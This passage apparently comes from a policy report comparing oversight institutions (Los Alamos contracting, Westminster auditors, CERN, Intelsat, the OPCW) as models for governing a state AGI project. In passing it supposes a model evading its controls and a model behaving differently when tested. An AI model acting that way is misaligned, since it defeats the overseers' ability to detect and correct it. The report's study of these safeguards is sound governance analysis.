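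Software that a company developed at its own expense gets better protection. Triad may withhold it unless the contract provides otherwise, and if the government receives it, the government's use is limited. An AI company that lent a model to Los Alamos could therefore keep ownership of the weights. A state AGI project would more likely pay for the training itself, in which case this protection would not apply.

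### Orders and refusals

NNSA decides what work Los Alamos does, and Triad is supposed to use its own expertise to decide how to do it, but the contract lets officials give quite detailed instructions. The table lists the main ones.

| What the government wants | Who can order it | What Triad can do |
|---|---|---|
| A different line of inquiry within the agreed work | An NNSA technical representative, in writing | Suspend the instruction if it seems to exceed the representative's authority; the contracting officer then decides |
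| Work outside the agreed scope | The contracting officer, through a change order | Claim extra costs where the contract allows |
| Compliance with a new department rule | The contracting officer | Report the likely effects within 30 days |
| A halt to some or all work | The contracting officer, for up to 90 days | Stop, then claim costs caused by the delay |
| An end to the contract | The contracting officer, if this is in the government's interest | Claim its costs and a share of the fee |

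Triad's right to object is therefore mostly a right to ask whether the correct official gave the order. It can insist on written instructions, which would create evidence for an inspector. It must also obey federal and state law, so it has a good reason to refuse an illegal search of politicians' messages. A lawful but reckless order is harder to refuse, because Triad must promptly comply if the contracting officer confirms that the order falls within the agreed work.

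As an exception, Triad must immediately stop any activity that is imminently dangerous to the life or health of workers, the public or the environment, and any federal or contractor employee may order the stop. NNSA then issues a formal order. An AGI project could usefully copy this rule, because an engineer who saw a model evading its controls could order a stop without first finding a sympathetic manager. But because the rule concerns imminent danger, it would not obviously cover political misuse of the system or harm that might occur months later.

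The contract also protects some kinds of speech. Scientists may publish and take part in open debate, within the limits of secrecy and other rules. Triad may not charge the government for enforcing nondisclosure agreements that do not preserve employees' legal rights to report wrongdoing and communicate with Congress. The right to communicate with Congress comes from statutes, but the promise of scientific freedom is in a part of the contract that the contracting officer may rewrite without Triad's consent after certain changes in law, regulation or policy.

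### Changing the contractor

The Department of Energy used its strongest power over the University of California in 2003, when it announced that it would open the Los Alamos contract to competition. The laboratory had lost track of computer drives holding secrets, and investigators had found employees misusing government purchasing accounts. *UC wins management of Los Alamos lab* (Su, 2005) reported that the university still won the contract, with three corporate partners. Their new company, Los Alamos National Security, could earn up to about $79 million a year, while the university's previous fee had been below $10 million.

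Despite the larger fee, Los Alamos packed a drum of waste with an unsuitable absorbent, and in February 2014 the drum burst in an underground store near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and released radiation. NNSA cut the company's fee for that year by about 90 per cent and later decided to put the contract out to bid again. It received four valid proposals, according to Exchange Monitor. NNSA chose Triad in June 2018, and none of the losing bidders protested (Leone, 2018, *Triad Appears to Lock Up Los Alamos Contract, With No Protests Filed*).

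The department can punish a bad operator by opening its contract to competition, without closing the laboratory. Most of the scientists stay and work for the new operator. Because most of them would stay, an operator cannot easily gain leverage by threatening to leave. AT&T ran Sandia, another weapons laboratory, for more than forty years and chose to leave in 1993. The laboratory continued operating under Martin Marietta.

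The University of California has been part of every organization that has run Los Alamos, which suggests that the department values continuity more than the contract competitions imply. This also gives the university some bargaining power before a contract begins. Once it begins, the government holds the right to terminate it, and Triad's three owners have jointly guaranteed the company's performance, so they can't properly resign in protest mid-term, although individual employees can.

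### Independent technical advice

The best protection for scientific judgment at the weapons laboratories is a statute. The directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must each report every year on whether the nuclear weapons they look after are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs an underground test to resolve a problem. The secretaries of energy and defence may add comments, but must pass the reports unchanged to the president, who must send them to Congress.

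A rule about the director's reports gives less protection to staff below the director. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a founder of Livermore, told senior officials that an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion was progressing much faster than it was. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at the laboratory, wrote letters correcting him. Livermore's director would not send them, and Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. A university ran the laboratory under contract, so employment by a contractor did not guarantee that honest advice would reach the government. The laboratory's own leaders had reason to keep an influential supporter and a well-funded project.

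Two official reviews later looked at how the government treated its laboratories. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, led a panel that reported to Congress in 2014. The panel found that relations between NNSA and its contractors had become badly strained. Too many officials could demand information or object to decisions, and few of them were responsible for getting the work done. The panel thought chasing award fees distracted managers, and it preferred fixed fees.

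Congress created NNSA in 2000 as a partly separate agency within the Department of Energy, after a series of security scandals. Augustine and Mies concluded that the separation had failed, and wanted a stronger energy secretary with clear responsibility for nuclear weapons. This was a sensible remedy for confused management, but it would worsen the problem of control by one official, because fewer people could delay the secretary's instructions.

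In 2015 a commission led by Jared Cohon, a former university president, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy energy secretary, reported on all 17 laboratories. It praised their research but found that trust had eroded. It recommended that the department decide what the laboratories should do and leave them to work out how. The commission counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades, many of which had reached similar conclusions. It also defended the funds that directors may spend on research proposed by their own scientists rather than chosen by headquarters.

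Both reviews mainly concerned paperwork, safety rules and divided authority. They are good evidence that the department can use a contract to supervise a laboratory in detail, but much weaker evidence about whether the department has changed scientists' conclusions. The complaints in them came largely from laboratories that wanted fewer inspections, whereas an AGI project might need many.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

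J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war. Army security officers objected to clearing him because of his communist associations, but Groves ordered the clearance in 1943 because he thought the project needed Oppenheimer. In 1954 the government cited the same associations when it revoked his clearance.

By then Oppenheimer directed the Institute for Advanced Study and was a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the laboratories from the Army. In 1949 he had advised against an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman had gone ahead with it. In November 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep secrets from Oppenheimer, and in December the commission suspended his clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let him choose between resigning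 and facing a hearing.

Oppenheimer chose the hearing, which lasted about four weeks in the spring of 1954. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during secret evidence, and the FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, the day before his consultancy was due to end, the commission upheld that decision by four votes to one, but cited his character and associations instead.

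Strauss could have stopped consulting Oppenheimer or let his consultancy expire, but a hearing was more useful to Strauss because it showed other scientists what might happen if they gave unwelcome advice. Oppenheimer kept his job in Princeton but lost his influence on nuclear policy. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the 1954 decision to revoke his clearance and said that the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules.

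Someone who loses a clearance today may have little more protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the tribunal for federal employees could not review the merits of a clearance decision when hearing an appeal against dismissal. Contractor employees can appeal through the Department of Energy's procedure, but the department still makes the decision. Triad may not give anyone classified information without the required authorisation, so it could not protect a director whose clearance the department had revoked.

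A president can also put pressure on the employer. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned from the company within days. Such an order would be much harder for Triad to withstand than for a software company, because Triad has only one business and much of it is secret.

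### Staff and budgets since 2025

Contractor status gave laboratory employees some protection in the second Trump administration. In February 2025 the administration dismissed as many as 350 NNSA employees, according to press accounts, in a wider purge of recent federal hires, then reversed nearly all the dismissals within days. The purge did not include the scientists at Los Alamos, who are not federal employees. During the government shutdown that autumn, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 of its staff, while the contractors kept working for a time on money they had already received.

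The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado was more exposed. In May 2025 its contractor laid off 114 people, which the laboratory attributed to stop-work orders from federal agencies, new federal directives and budget changes. The administration also proposed cutting the department's renewable energy office by about three-quarters for 2026. Congress rejected most of that cut, but the layoffs had already happened. In December 2025 the department renamed the site the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

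The administration achieved this by reducing or stopping the work, which left the contractor with too many employees. It did not have to dismiss any scientists itself. Changing a laboratory's priorities is a normal power of an elected government, and nobody should expect a contract to preserve every research programme. But the same method would work against an AGI project's safety team if the department stopped authorising the team's research while continuing to pay for larger models.

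### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump gave the laboratories a central part in federal AI policy. His executive order created the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific research. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, he compared the order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order is much narrower than one to build AGI, but it would assemble many of the same resources.

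The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the energy secretary to establish and operate a shared computing platform and lets him put a senior political appointee in charge of day-to-day operations. The president's science adviser provides general leadership. The platform uses the national laboratories' supercomputers, according to Tech Policy Press, and the department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* identifies Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, as the programme's director.

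A contractor-operated laboratory usually decides how to carry out work the department has chosen. A shared platform moves some of those decisions to headquarters, including who gets computing time and which data a model may use. The contractors still employ the engineers, but a political appointee can run the system that connects the laboratories' machines.

AI companies supply much of the rest. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations to support the Genesis Mission, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. These agreements give several parties some control over the same system. At Los Alamos the government owns the computer, Triad operates it and OpenAI owns the model. A model can run on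 a closed network only if a copy of its weights is stored there, so the company can keep legal ownership while the government has the physical copy.

Ownership of the machines is also becoming more complicated. Under a partnership announced in October 2025 for two AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department provides the site, the chipmaker AMD and its partners provide machines and investment, and both sides share the computing power. A company with its own equipment at a laboratory has more bargaining power than Triad, because the department can replace an operator more easily than the equipment.

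The department can also exclude suppliers. A clause on nuclear weapons and national security systems lets NNSA tell Triad not to use a particular subcontractor because of a risk that an adversary might tamper with the supply, and no federal court may review the decision. The power is meant to protect nuclear weapons from spying and sabotage. If a secretary misused it against an AI company that had refused a request, the company would struggle to challenge the decision.

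### A second employer under one secretary

Besides Bacher's letter and the dismissals of 2025, defenders of the GOCO model can point to the independence of the universities and laboratory staff. Universities care about their academic reputations, and their leaders can call members of Congress or speak to the press. Staff have colleagues outside the government and can find other work, especially in AI. A president who wanted to misuse a laboratory's AI model would need cooperation from people whose careers do not depend on him. This matters most when the misuse requires many skilled employees over a long period, because they would have time to object and one of them would probably disclose it.

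The contractor's independence matters less when the president wants something that a few people can do quickly. Copying a set of model weights might take a handful of engineers a few hours. The secretary would already own the computers and the data, and he could send federal staff or another contractor to make the copy if Triad's employees refused. A later complaint from the university would not undo the copying.

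The contract also concentrates power that Congress usually divides. A president often needs a statute or a lengthy rulemaking to change an ordinary agency's structure. The energy secretary can change a laboratory's work, rules, senior staff and operator through contracting officers who answer to him, using money that Congress has already appropriated. A contracting officer is usually a career civil servant with her own legal duties and could refuse to sign an unlawful change, but the secretary could then give the job to someone else.

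Congress could write better terms into law. It could bar any transfer of an AGI model's weights without the approval of the operator's governing board, forbid the secretary to remove the director without telling Congress why, and have the director report on the model's dangers as the directors of the weapons laboratories report on the stockpile. The reporting rule would be the easiest to defend in court, because Congress has required similar reports for years and they don't stop the president from acting. A board's veto over government property would be much harder to defend, particularly if the president wanted the model for the armed forces.

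## Officers of parliament and audit offices in Westminster democracies

In Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, ministers sit in parliament, and their party or coalition usually has a majority in the chamber that keeps them in office. A prime minister with a secure majority therefore already leads most of the legislators whose votes he needs to change the law protecting the head of an audit office, whereas an American president who wants to change the law protecting GAO's head has to persuade legislators who may belong to the other party.

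In Westminster democracies, an officer of parliament answers to the legislature and not to ministers. Auditors are the oldest example, and some parliaments also have ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against the government, or commissioners for children or the environment. These countries have no equivalent of the rule in *Bowsher*, so a parliament can give control over ministers' spending to an official it can remove. But a majority can usually take that power away as easily as it gave it, so the officer's independence depends on steps that require agreement from someone outside the governing party.

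### Choosing and removing four auditors

In Britain, under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the prime minister asks the House of Commons to request the appointment of a Comptroller and Auditor General, but must first get the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts. The chair is an opposition MP, so one political opponent can block a nomination even if the majority supports it. However, the requirement that the chair come from the opposition is in the rules of the House rather than the Act, so a majority could change it without passing a law.

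The Government of Canada's *Auditor General Act* (2022) requires the cabinet to consult the party leaders in both Houses and then win a vote in each before appointing an auditor general. Consultation does not give the other parties a veto. In 2011 a Conservative majority approved Michael Ferguson even though opposition parties objected that he did not speak French well enough. The rule is still an improvement on the one in the Government of Canada's *Auditor General Act* (2002), in force until December 2006, which let the cabinet make the appointment without asking Parliament.

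The Australian prime minister recommends a candidate for auditor-general, according to the recruiter Hudson's notice for the post, *Career Defining, National Leadership Opportunity*. Under the *Auditor-General Act 1997*, a joint committee of both Houses must approve the choice. Government members normally hold most of the committee's seats, so its veto matters mainly when some of them have doubts about the candidate. In New Zealand, the Crown chose the auditor until 2001, according to Buchanan and Simpkins's *A New Age for Public Auditing*. The House of Representatives now recommends a candidate to the Governor-General, and the parties usually try to agree on one.

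| | UK | Canada | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Prime minister | Cabinet | Prime minister | The House |
| Who else must agree | Chair of the Committee of Public Accounts, then the Commons | Both Houses | Joint committee | Nobody |
| Term, not renewable | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | Up to 7 years |
| Who can remove | Both Houses | Both Houses | Both Houses | The House |
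| Grounds for removal | None listed | "Cause" | Misbehaviour or incapacity | Disability, bankruptcy, neglect of duty or misconduct |
| Who shapes the budget request | A commission of MPs | Government | Government, with advice from the joint committee | A committee chaired by the Speaker |

A second chamber protects the auditor more than the listed grounds for removal do. A British government has no guaranteed majority in the House of Lords, which would have to join the Commons in asking the monarch to remove the auditor. But the Lords can only delay an ordinary bill, for about a year, so a determined government might find it easier to abolish the office by statute than to dismiss the auditor. Australian governments rarely control the Senate, which can block either step. New Zealand has only one chamber, and when it is not in session the cabinet can have the auditor suspended on the listed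 grounds. The *Public Audit Act 2001* ends any such suspension two months after the next session begins.

Britain also limits the jobs an auditor can hope for after leaving office. For two years, a former Comptroller and Auditor General may not take a post filled by the government or work for any body whose accounts the office audits. GAO's lifetime annuity has a similar purpose, but the British rule is stricter, because an auditor who doesn't need the money might still want a government post such as an ambassadorship.

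### Vacancies

The four countries differ most in how they handle a vacancy. New Zealand's auditor stays on until a successor arrives, and a deputy, whom the House also recommended, covers any gap. The Australian minister can name an acting head without asking the committee. Canada's cabinet can appoint any qualified auditor for up to six months.

Canada used a similar clause in September 2025, when the cabinet named Jason Jacques interim Parliamentary Budget Officer for six months. The officer estimates for Parliament what the government's plans will cost. Within weeks Jacques told MPs that the government's finances were on an unsustainable path, and Conservatives called for him to be given the job permanently. Although he was evidently not timid, he was criticising ministers who would decide whether to nominate him, a position that a single long term is meant to prevent. An AGI project's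 inspector should have a deputy chosen by the same method, so that ministers cannot fill the vacancy on their own if the inspector resigns.

### Who decides the auditor's budget

The British arrangement is the strongest. The National Audit Office, which employs the Comptroller and Auditor General's staff, sends its estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs that includes only one minister. The commission can change the figure before it goes to the Commons. It must consider the Treasury's advice but need not follow it. According to Horowhenua District Council's *Office of the Auditor General*, New Zealand's auditor reports to the Officers of Parliament Committee, which the Speaker chairs. That committee also examines the office's funding request.

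In Australia the joint committee can ask to see the audit office's draft budget and make recommendations, but the government decides how much funding to propose. In January 2020 the office criticised how the government had awarded sports grants, and the minister responsible resigned. In September it reported that the government had paid about A$30 million for land near Sydney's new airport that was later valued at A$3 million. The auditor-general, Grant Hehir, had asked Prime Minister Scott Morrison for more money, but the October budget gave the office about A$14 million less than the year before, and the office planned fewer audits of how well programmes were run.

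Opposition politicians called this revenge. The timing was suspicious, though a rule that cuts most agencies' running costs every year had already been straining the office's budget before either report. The next budget, in May 2021, added about A$60 million over four years. Whatever the motive, the auditor had to request money from the person he was auditing, and a committee that could only make recommendations did not prevent the cut.

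Canada had a quieter version of the same dispute. In 2019 its audit office said it was C$10.8 million a year short and had dropped some planned audits. The government raised its funding in 2020, after a change of auditor and many complaints from MPs. Neither government cut its auditor's salary or questioned her tenure. An audit office whose head has a secure position can still lose the staff it needs to examine something as technical as an AI model.

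### Access and secrecy

Australia's auditor-general has stronger powers to obtain evidence than the head of the GAO. The auditor-general can order anyone to hand over documents or answer questions on oath, and can enter government premises at any reasonable time. Claims of legal privilege or public interest do not override these powers. The auditor-general can also examine companies that receive federal money for a federal purpose, so a contractor training a model for the federal government could not refuse to be examined. Nobody may tell the auditor-general whether or how to conduct an audit.

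Under the text on the Federal Register of Legislation, three exceptions would matter to an AGI project. If ministers set the project up as a government business enterprise, the auditor could examine its performance only when the joint committee asked. If they put it inside an intelligence agency, they could modify the auditor's powers by regulation. And the attorney-general, who is a minister, can certify that publishing a piece of information would harm, for example, defence, security or a company's commercial interests. The auditor must then leave the information out of the public report and may not disclose it to Parliament, but can include it in a separate report to the prime minister and other ministers.

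Attorney-General Christian Porter was the first to use this power, in 2018, on an audit of the Hawkei, an armoured vehicle that the army was buying from the French company Thales. His certificate covered passages on whether the vehicle was good value for money. The auditor had to publish the report without them and say that a certificate was the reason, so the censorship was at least visible. But members of Parliament could not read the auditor's full conclusions on a contract worth more than A$1 billion. An administration could make a much stronger case for secrecy about a model that could break into foreign networks.

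### Stopping the money

The words "Comptroller" and "Controller" in the British and New Zealand titles refer to an older job than auditing. Before the British Treasury can draw money from the government's main account at the Bank of England, the Comptroller and Auditor General has to confirm that Parliament has authorised it. An American court would probably strike down a similar power over the Treasury if Congress could remove the official who held it. Canada's auditor once approved government cheques too, but in 1931 Parliament gave that job to an official in the finance department.

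An officer who must approve payments can block proper spending as well as improper spending. In January 1811 George III was too ill to sign the usual warrant for money that Parliament had already voted for the army and navy. Lord Grenville, the Auditor of the Exchequer, refused to release the money, and both Houses had to pass a resolution ordering the payment. Grenville was not a neutral official, because he was also a leader of the opposition.

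New Zealand's Controller mainly checks government spending but can also intervene. The Office of the Auditor-General's *The Controller function* describes the process. Parliament authorises spending through appropriations, each of which limits the purpose, the amount and usually the year. If ministers need more between budgets, the cabinet can draw on a general advance from Parliament called imprest supply, but a further Act must cover that spending by 30 June. The Treasury reports to the Controller during the year, and his auditors compare what departments spent with what Parliament allowed. If he finds a breach, he can require the minister to explain it to the House. If he believes a payment would be unlawful, he can order payments from the government's bank accounts to stop.

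In December 2020 the New Zealand government bought Ihumātao, near Auckland airport, for NZ$29.9 million, using money set aside for a housing programme. The Crown had confiscated the land from Māori in the 1860s, and protesters had occupied it to stop a company building houses there. The ministry had not obtained the correct approvals for the purchase, and the auditor-general ruled that the payment was "unlawful until validated by Parliament", as BusinessDesk's *Auditor-General pots govt on Ihumātao spending* reported. The housing minister had to explain herself to the House and seek a law validating the payment, according to an opposition press release carried by Scoop.

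The ruling embarrassed the government but did not undo the purchase. Labour held 65 of the 120 seats and could pass the validating law without other parties' votes. The Controller also reached his conclusion after the ministry had paid. He is therefore better able to make ministers return to Parliament than to prevent a purchase that a majority wants.

Most breaches are more routine. In the year to June 2024, the Office of the Auditor-General counted 21, worth NZ$1.17 billion, or 0.62 per cent of the government's budget. Two of them, over tax debts and help for councils after storms, made up 86 per cent of the total. The Ombudsman's office, which also answers to Parliament, wrongly asked for and received NZ$2.58 million, and returned it after someone noticed the error. A system that detects errors like this would probably detect a department paying for an unauthorised training run, provided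 that Parliament had described the authorised one precisely.

A vague appropriation would leave the Controller little to enforce. The Controller's office found that the number of appropriations covering several years rose from 20 in 2008 to 167 in 2023, and thought that Parliament should have authorised some of the spending annually. New Zealand also exempts intelligence departments from its ban on unauthorised injections of capital. Control over funding would do little to restrain the project once it had its computers, because searching opposition politicians' messages with a finished model might cost too little for an auditor to notice in the accounts.

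### What an independence score measures

The World Bank's 2021 index of audit offices scored 118 of them, mostly in countries that borrow from the Bank, on ten questions, including how the head is appointed, how the office is funded and what access it has to records. The questions draw on principles that INTOSAI, the international association of audit offices, adopted in Mexico in 2007. Each answer earned zero, half a point or one point, and only South Africa and Seychelles scored ten.

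The index is useful for finding gaps in a statute. The Australian budget rules and the ministerial power to name an acting head, for example, would both deserve lower marks than New Zealand's equivalents. The total score is less informative because it weights every question equally, although good access to records is of little use if an ally of the prime minister decides which records to request. The index also focuses on current law and does not measure how easily a government could change it.

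### What a simple majority can undo

In Ontario, Canada's largest province, the Progressive Conservative government of Doug Ford announced on 15 November 2018 that it would close the independent offices of the environmental commissioner, the child and youth advocate and the French-language services commissioner. All three were officers of the legislature. The bill became law three weeks later, on 6 December. Ford's party had won 76 of the 124 seats with about 40 per cent of the vote, and the province has no second chamber.

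Because the government abolished the three officers' posts rather than dismissing the officers, it did not have to show that any of them had done something wrong. It called the change a merger that would save money, but a government that wanted fewer critics could have passed much the same bill. The auditor general took over the environmental reports, and the ombudsman took over complaints about children's services and French-language services. This kept some of the work going, but no one fully replaced the child advocate in speaking up for children in state care.

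Ministers can also keep an office but change its instructions. The UK's Electoral Commission regulates political donations and reports to a committee chaired by the Speaker of the Commons. The Elections Act 2022 lets a minister write a "strategy and policy statement" for the Commission, which both Houses must approve and the Commission must take into account. The commissioners objected that a governing party should not set priorities for the body that polices that party's campaign spending. Ministers replied that the Commission would still make its own decisions. In April 2022 the Lords voted to remove the power, the Commons put it back, and the Lords gave way. The first statement took effect in early 2024.

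The Commission can consider such a statement and still decide against the government, so the power is weaker than an order. But it is a form of direction, and the party that benefits can write it. A government might use a similar statement to tell an AI inspectorate to give more weight to national competitiveness, and inspectors could not easily call that improper.

Even the committees that protect an auditor depend on ordinary parliamentary votes. Australia's public accounts committee began work in 1913, but the government dissolved it in 1932 to save money, and Armstrong (2013) notes that Parliament did not re-establish it until 1952. A future parliament could also dissolve the committee that now approves the auditor's appointment.

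### Abolition in public

Defenders of the Westminster form reply that a government has to do all this openly. It must publish a bill, argue for it and make its own members vote for it, whereas President Trump could dismiss an agency head by email. Ontario's experience partly supports this argument. After French speakers protested and one of Ford's legislators, Amanda Simard, left his party, the government agreed to keep a French-language commissioner inside the ombudsman's office, but the other two offices still closed.

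The surviving officers could also still damage Ford politically. In August 2023 Ontario's auditor general reported that his government had favoured certain developers when it opened protected land around Toronto for building, and that the landowners stood to gain more than C$8 billion. The housing minister resigned, and in September Ford reversed the decision. He had the votes to abolish the auditor's office too, but doing so during the scandal would have confirmed what his critics were saying.

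Publicity works best when the officer has already told people something they care about. Voters can understand a land deal, but an inspector's warning that a model behaves differently when tested might not cause the same outcry, especially if most of the evidence is secret. A government can also weaken an office quietly, without a dramatic vote, by leaving it short of money, choosing a mild acting head or certifying that a finding must stay out of the report.

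A few provisions of New Zealand's electoral law, including the voting age and the length of a parliament's term, can change only with the support of 75 per cent of MPs or a majority in a referendum. The section that imposes this rule is not protected in the same way, so a simple majority could lawfully repeal it first. No government has done so since Parliament adopted the first version in 1956, largely because both main parties would regard it as cheating. Parliament could protect an AI inspector's office with a similar rule, but the rule would do little to restrain governments until several had lost an argument with the inspector and left the office alone.

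## Organisations founded by treaty

Ontario's government could close three watchdogs in three weeks because nobody outside the province had to agree. When several countries found an organisation by treaty, no government can rewrite its rules alone, and its head answers to all of them together. This protects the head from any one president or prime minister better than most national laws do. But the members' executives normally choose and instruct the delegates who vote on its council, so they still control their own countries' votes.

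### CERN as a legal person

CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva, is the usual model for an international AI laboratory. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) could take effect only after seven states had ratified it. These states had to include Switzerland, as the host, and account for at least three-quarters of the planned contributions. The Convention took effect in September 1954.

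A treaty binds governments, so CERN's members also agreed to give the laboratory legal personality in their territories, which lets it own property, hire people, make contracts and go to court in its own name. CERN, not Switzerland or France, owns the accelerators, whereas the US government owns Los Alamos. CERN also agrees with its members on the immunities it needs, and it has more detailed agreements with its two host countries.

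Each member of CERN has one vote on its Council and pays a contribution based on its average national income over three years. Germany pays about a fifth of the total but, like Estonia, has one vote. The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all members to appoint a Director-General or dismiss one early, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. CERN had 25 members in 2025, so 17 had to agree.

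CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to try to influence them. The Council can expel a member that breaks its obligations if two-thirds of all the members agree, but it would be very unlikely to expel a large contributor over a few private attempts to influence staff.

Every member must accept any change to the convention in writing, but leaving is much easier. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the country gives notice, so a country that gave notice in March 2027 would leave at the end of 2028. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. The Council can make sudden exits harder by setting a minimum period for taking part in a particular programme, and an AGI project could use such a rule while it was paying for its data centres.

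Under the convention, CERN may do no work for military requirements and must publish its results or make them generally available, which would not suit an AGI project. Openness helps countries trust a shared laboratory, because nobody has to wonder what the others are learning from it. A project whose model could break into foreign networks could not publish the weights, so its members would need some other reason to trust one another.

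### Intelsat and weighted votes

In the 1960s, governments set up Intelsat, an international organisation, to own and run a network of communications satellites. The United States had a much better deal there than one vote out of 25 in return for most of the funding, which it would be unlikely to accept for an AGI project. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recounts the history.

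Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build the satellite network with other countries. Its shareholders were telecommunications companies and members of the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Under interim agreements signed in 1964, COMSAT managed the system, and each member's votes depended on its expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The US began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could not fall below 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined.

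The other members had some protection on fourteen important decisions, which needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so the US needed the support of at least one European government. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The Europeans could then delay a launch but could not stop it if the other three sided with the US. No decision could pass against American opposition. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

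The US had accepted that it would have to renegotiate later. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent and gradually transferred management of the system from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then it faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the US no longer needed it to win friends, as it had during the Cold War. Congress had also threatened, in a 2000 law, to restrict Intelsat's American business unless it privatised. The US could not abolish Intelsat by itself, but it could make remaining a treaty organisation very expensive. An AGI project that sold most of its services to American customers would be open to the same pressure, and its founders would need to decide in advance who could buy the model weights.

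### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, inspects countries that have joined the treaty banning those weapons. Its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, won a second four-year term by acclamation in May 2000. He was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, and later said the Bush administration wanted him out because inspections there might weaken its case for war. The administration gave other reasons, including poor financial management and low staff morale.

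The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal hears employment disputes from many international bodies. According to its *Judgment No. 2232*, the US asked the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2002 to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained, so the motion fell short of the required two-thirds of the whole council. The US then called a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

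The Conference does not count abstentions, so 48 votes were enough even though they came from slightly fewer than half of the countries taking part. The same vote would have failed under CERN's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members. Many governments evidently did not want to defend Bustani openly or to vote him out, and CERN's rule would have let them protect him by abstaining.

Bustani also alleged that the US had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The Administrative Tribunal did not rule on this, but it wrote that the Conference had "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the US. In July 2003 the Tribunal held the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that if the members could dismiss a Director-General whenever they liked, every international official would be vulnerable to political pressure. It said that only grave misconduct might justify ending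 a term early, and only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body.

The OPCW had to pay Bustani €50,000 for the injury to him, plus his salary up to May 2005, minus what it had already paid him when he left. He had not asked for his job back, and his successor had been in it for about a year. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that the head of an international organisation has a political role as well as being an employee. The tribunal compensated Bustani as an employee, but the US kept the political result it wanted. By contrast, a judge kept Lisa Cook in office at the Federal Reserve while her case continued. A treaty for an AGI project could let its director stay in office until a tribunal had ruled.

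### Withdrawal and unpaid dues

A government that cannot control an organisation can stop paying for it or leave. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered executive departments to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the United Nations system (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The list included the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the UN climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Trump's administration was also choosing which UN activities to fund (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. will exit dozens of international organizations*, 2026).

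UN members have a legal duty to pay their share of the regular budget, and the American share is 22 per cent. Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* reports that the US paid the UN nothing in 2025 and made a small payment in February 2026. Dragu's *U.S. Keeps UN Afloat With $725 Million Payment* (2026) reports that the administration told Congress in August that it would pay another $725 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), the US still owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping at the end of September. Some of this debt has innocent or at least older causes, such as mismatched financial years and a limit that Congress put on peacekeeping payments in 1994.

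The World Health Organization (WHO) shows how little a treaty can do about a member that has decided to leave. Its constitution has no exit clause. When the US joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current year. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced on 22 January that the US had left. By the WHO's count, it still owed about $280 million.

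In May 2026 a committee of the WHO's members agreed to suspend America's voting rights from May 2027 if its debt remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Only a member has voting rights to suspend, so the committee was in effect refusing to recognise America's withdrawal. By then the WHO had cut its planned budget by 21 per cent and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

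Most of the lost money had been voluntary. The US had paid an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. An AGI project should therefore get as much of its funding as possible from binding contributions, and collect the money for its computers before building them. Even then, a large member could bargain by threatening not to pay for the next generation of machines.

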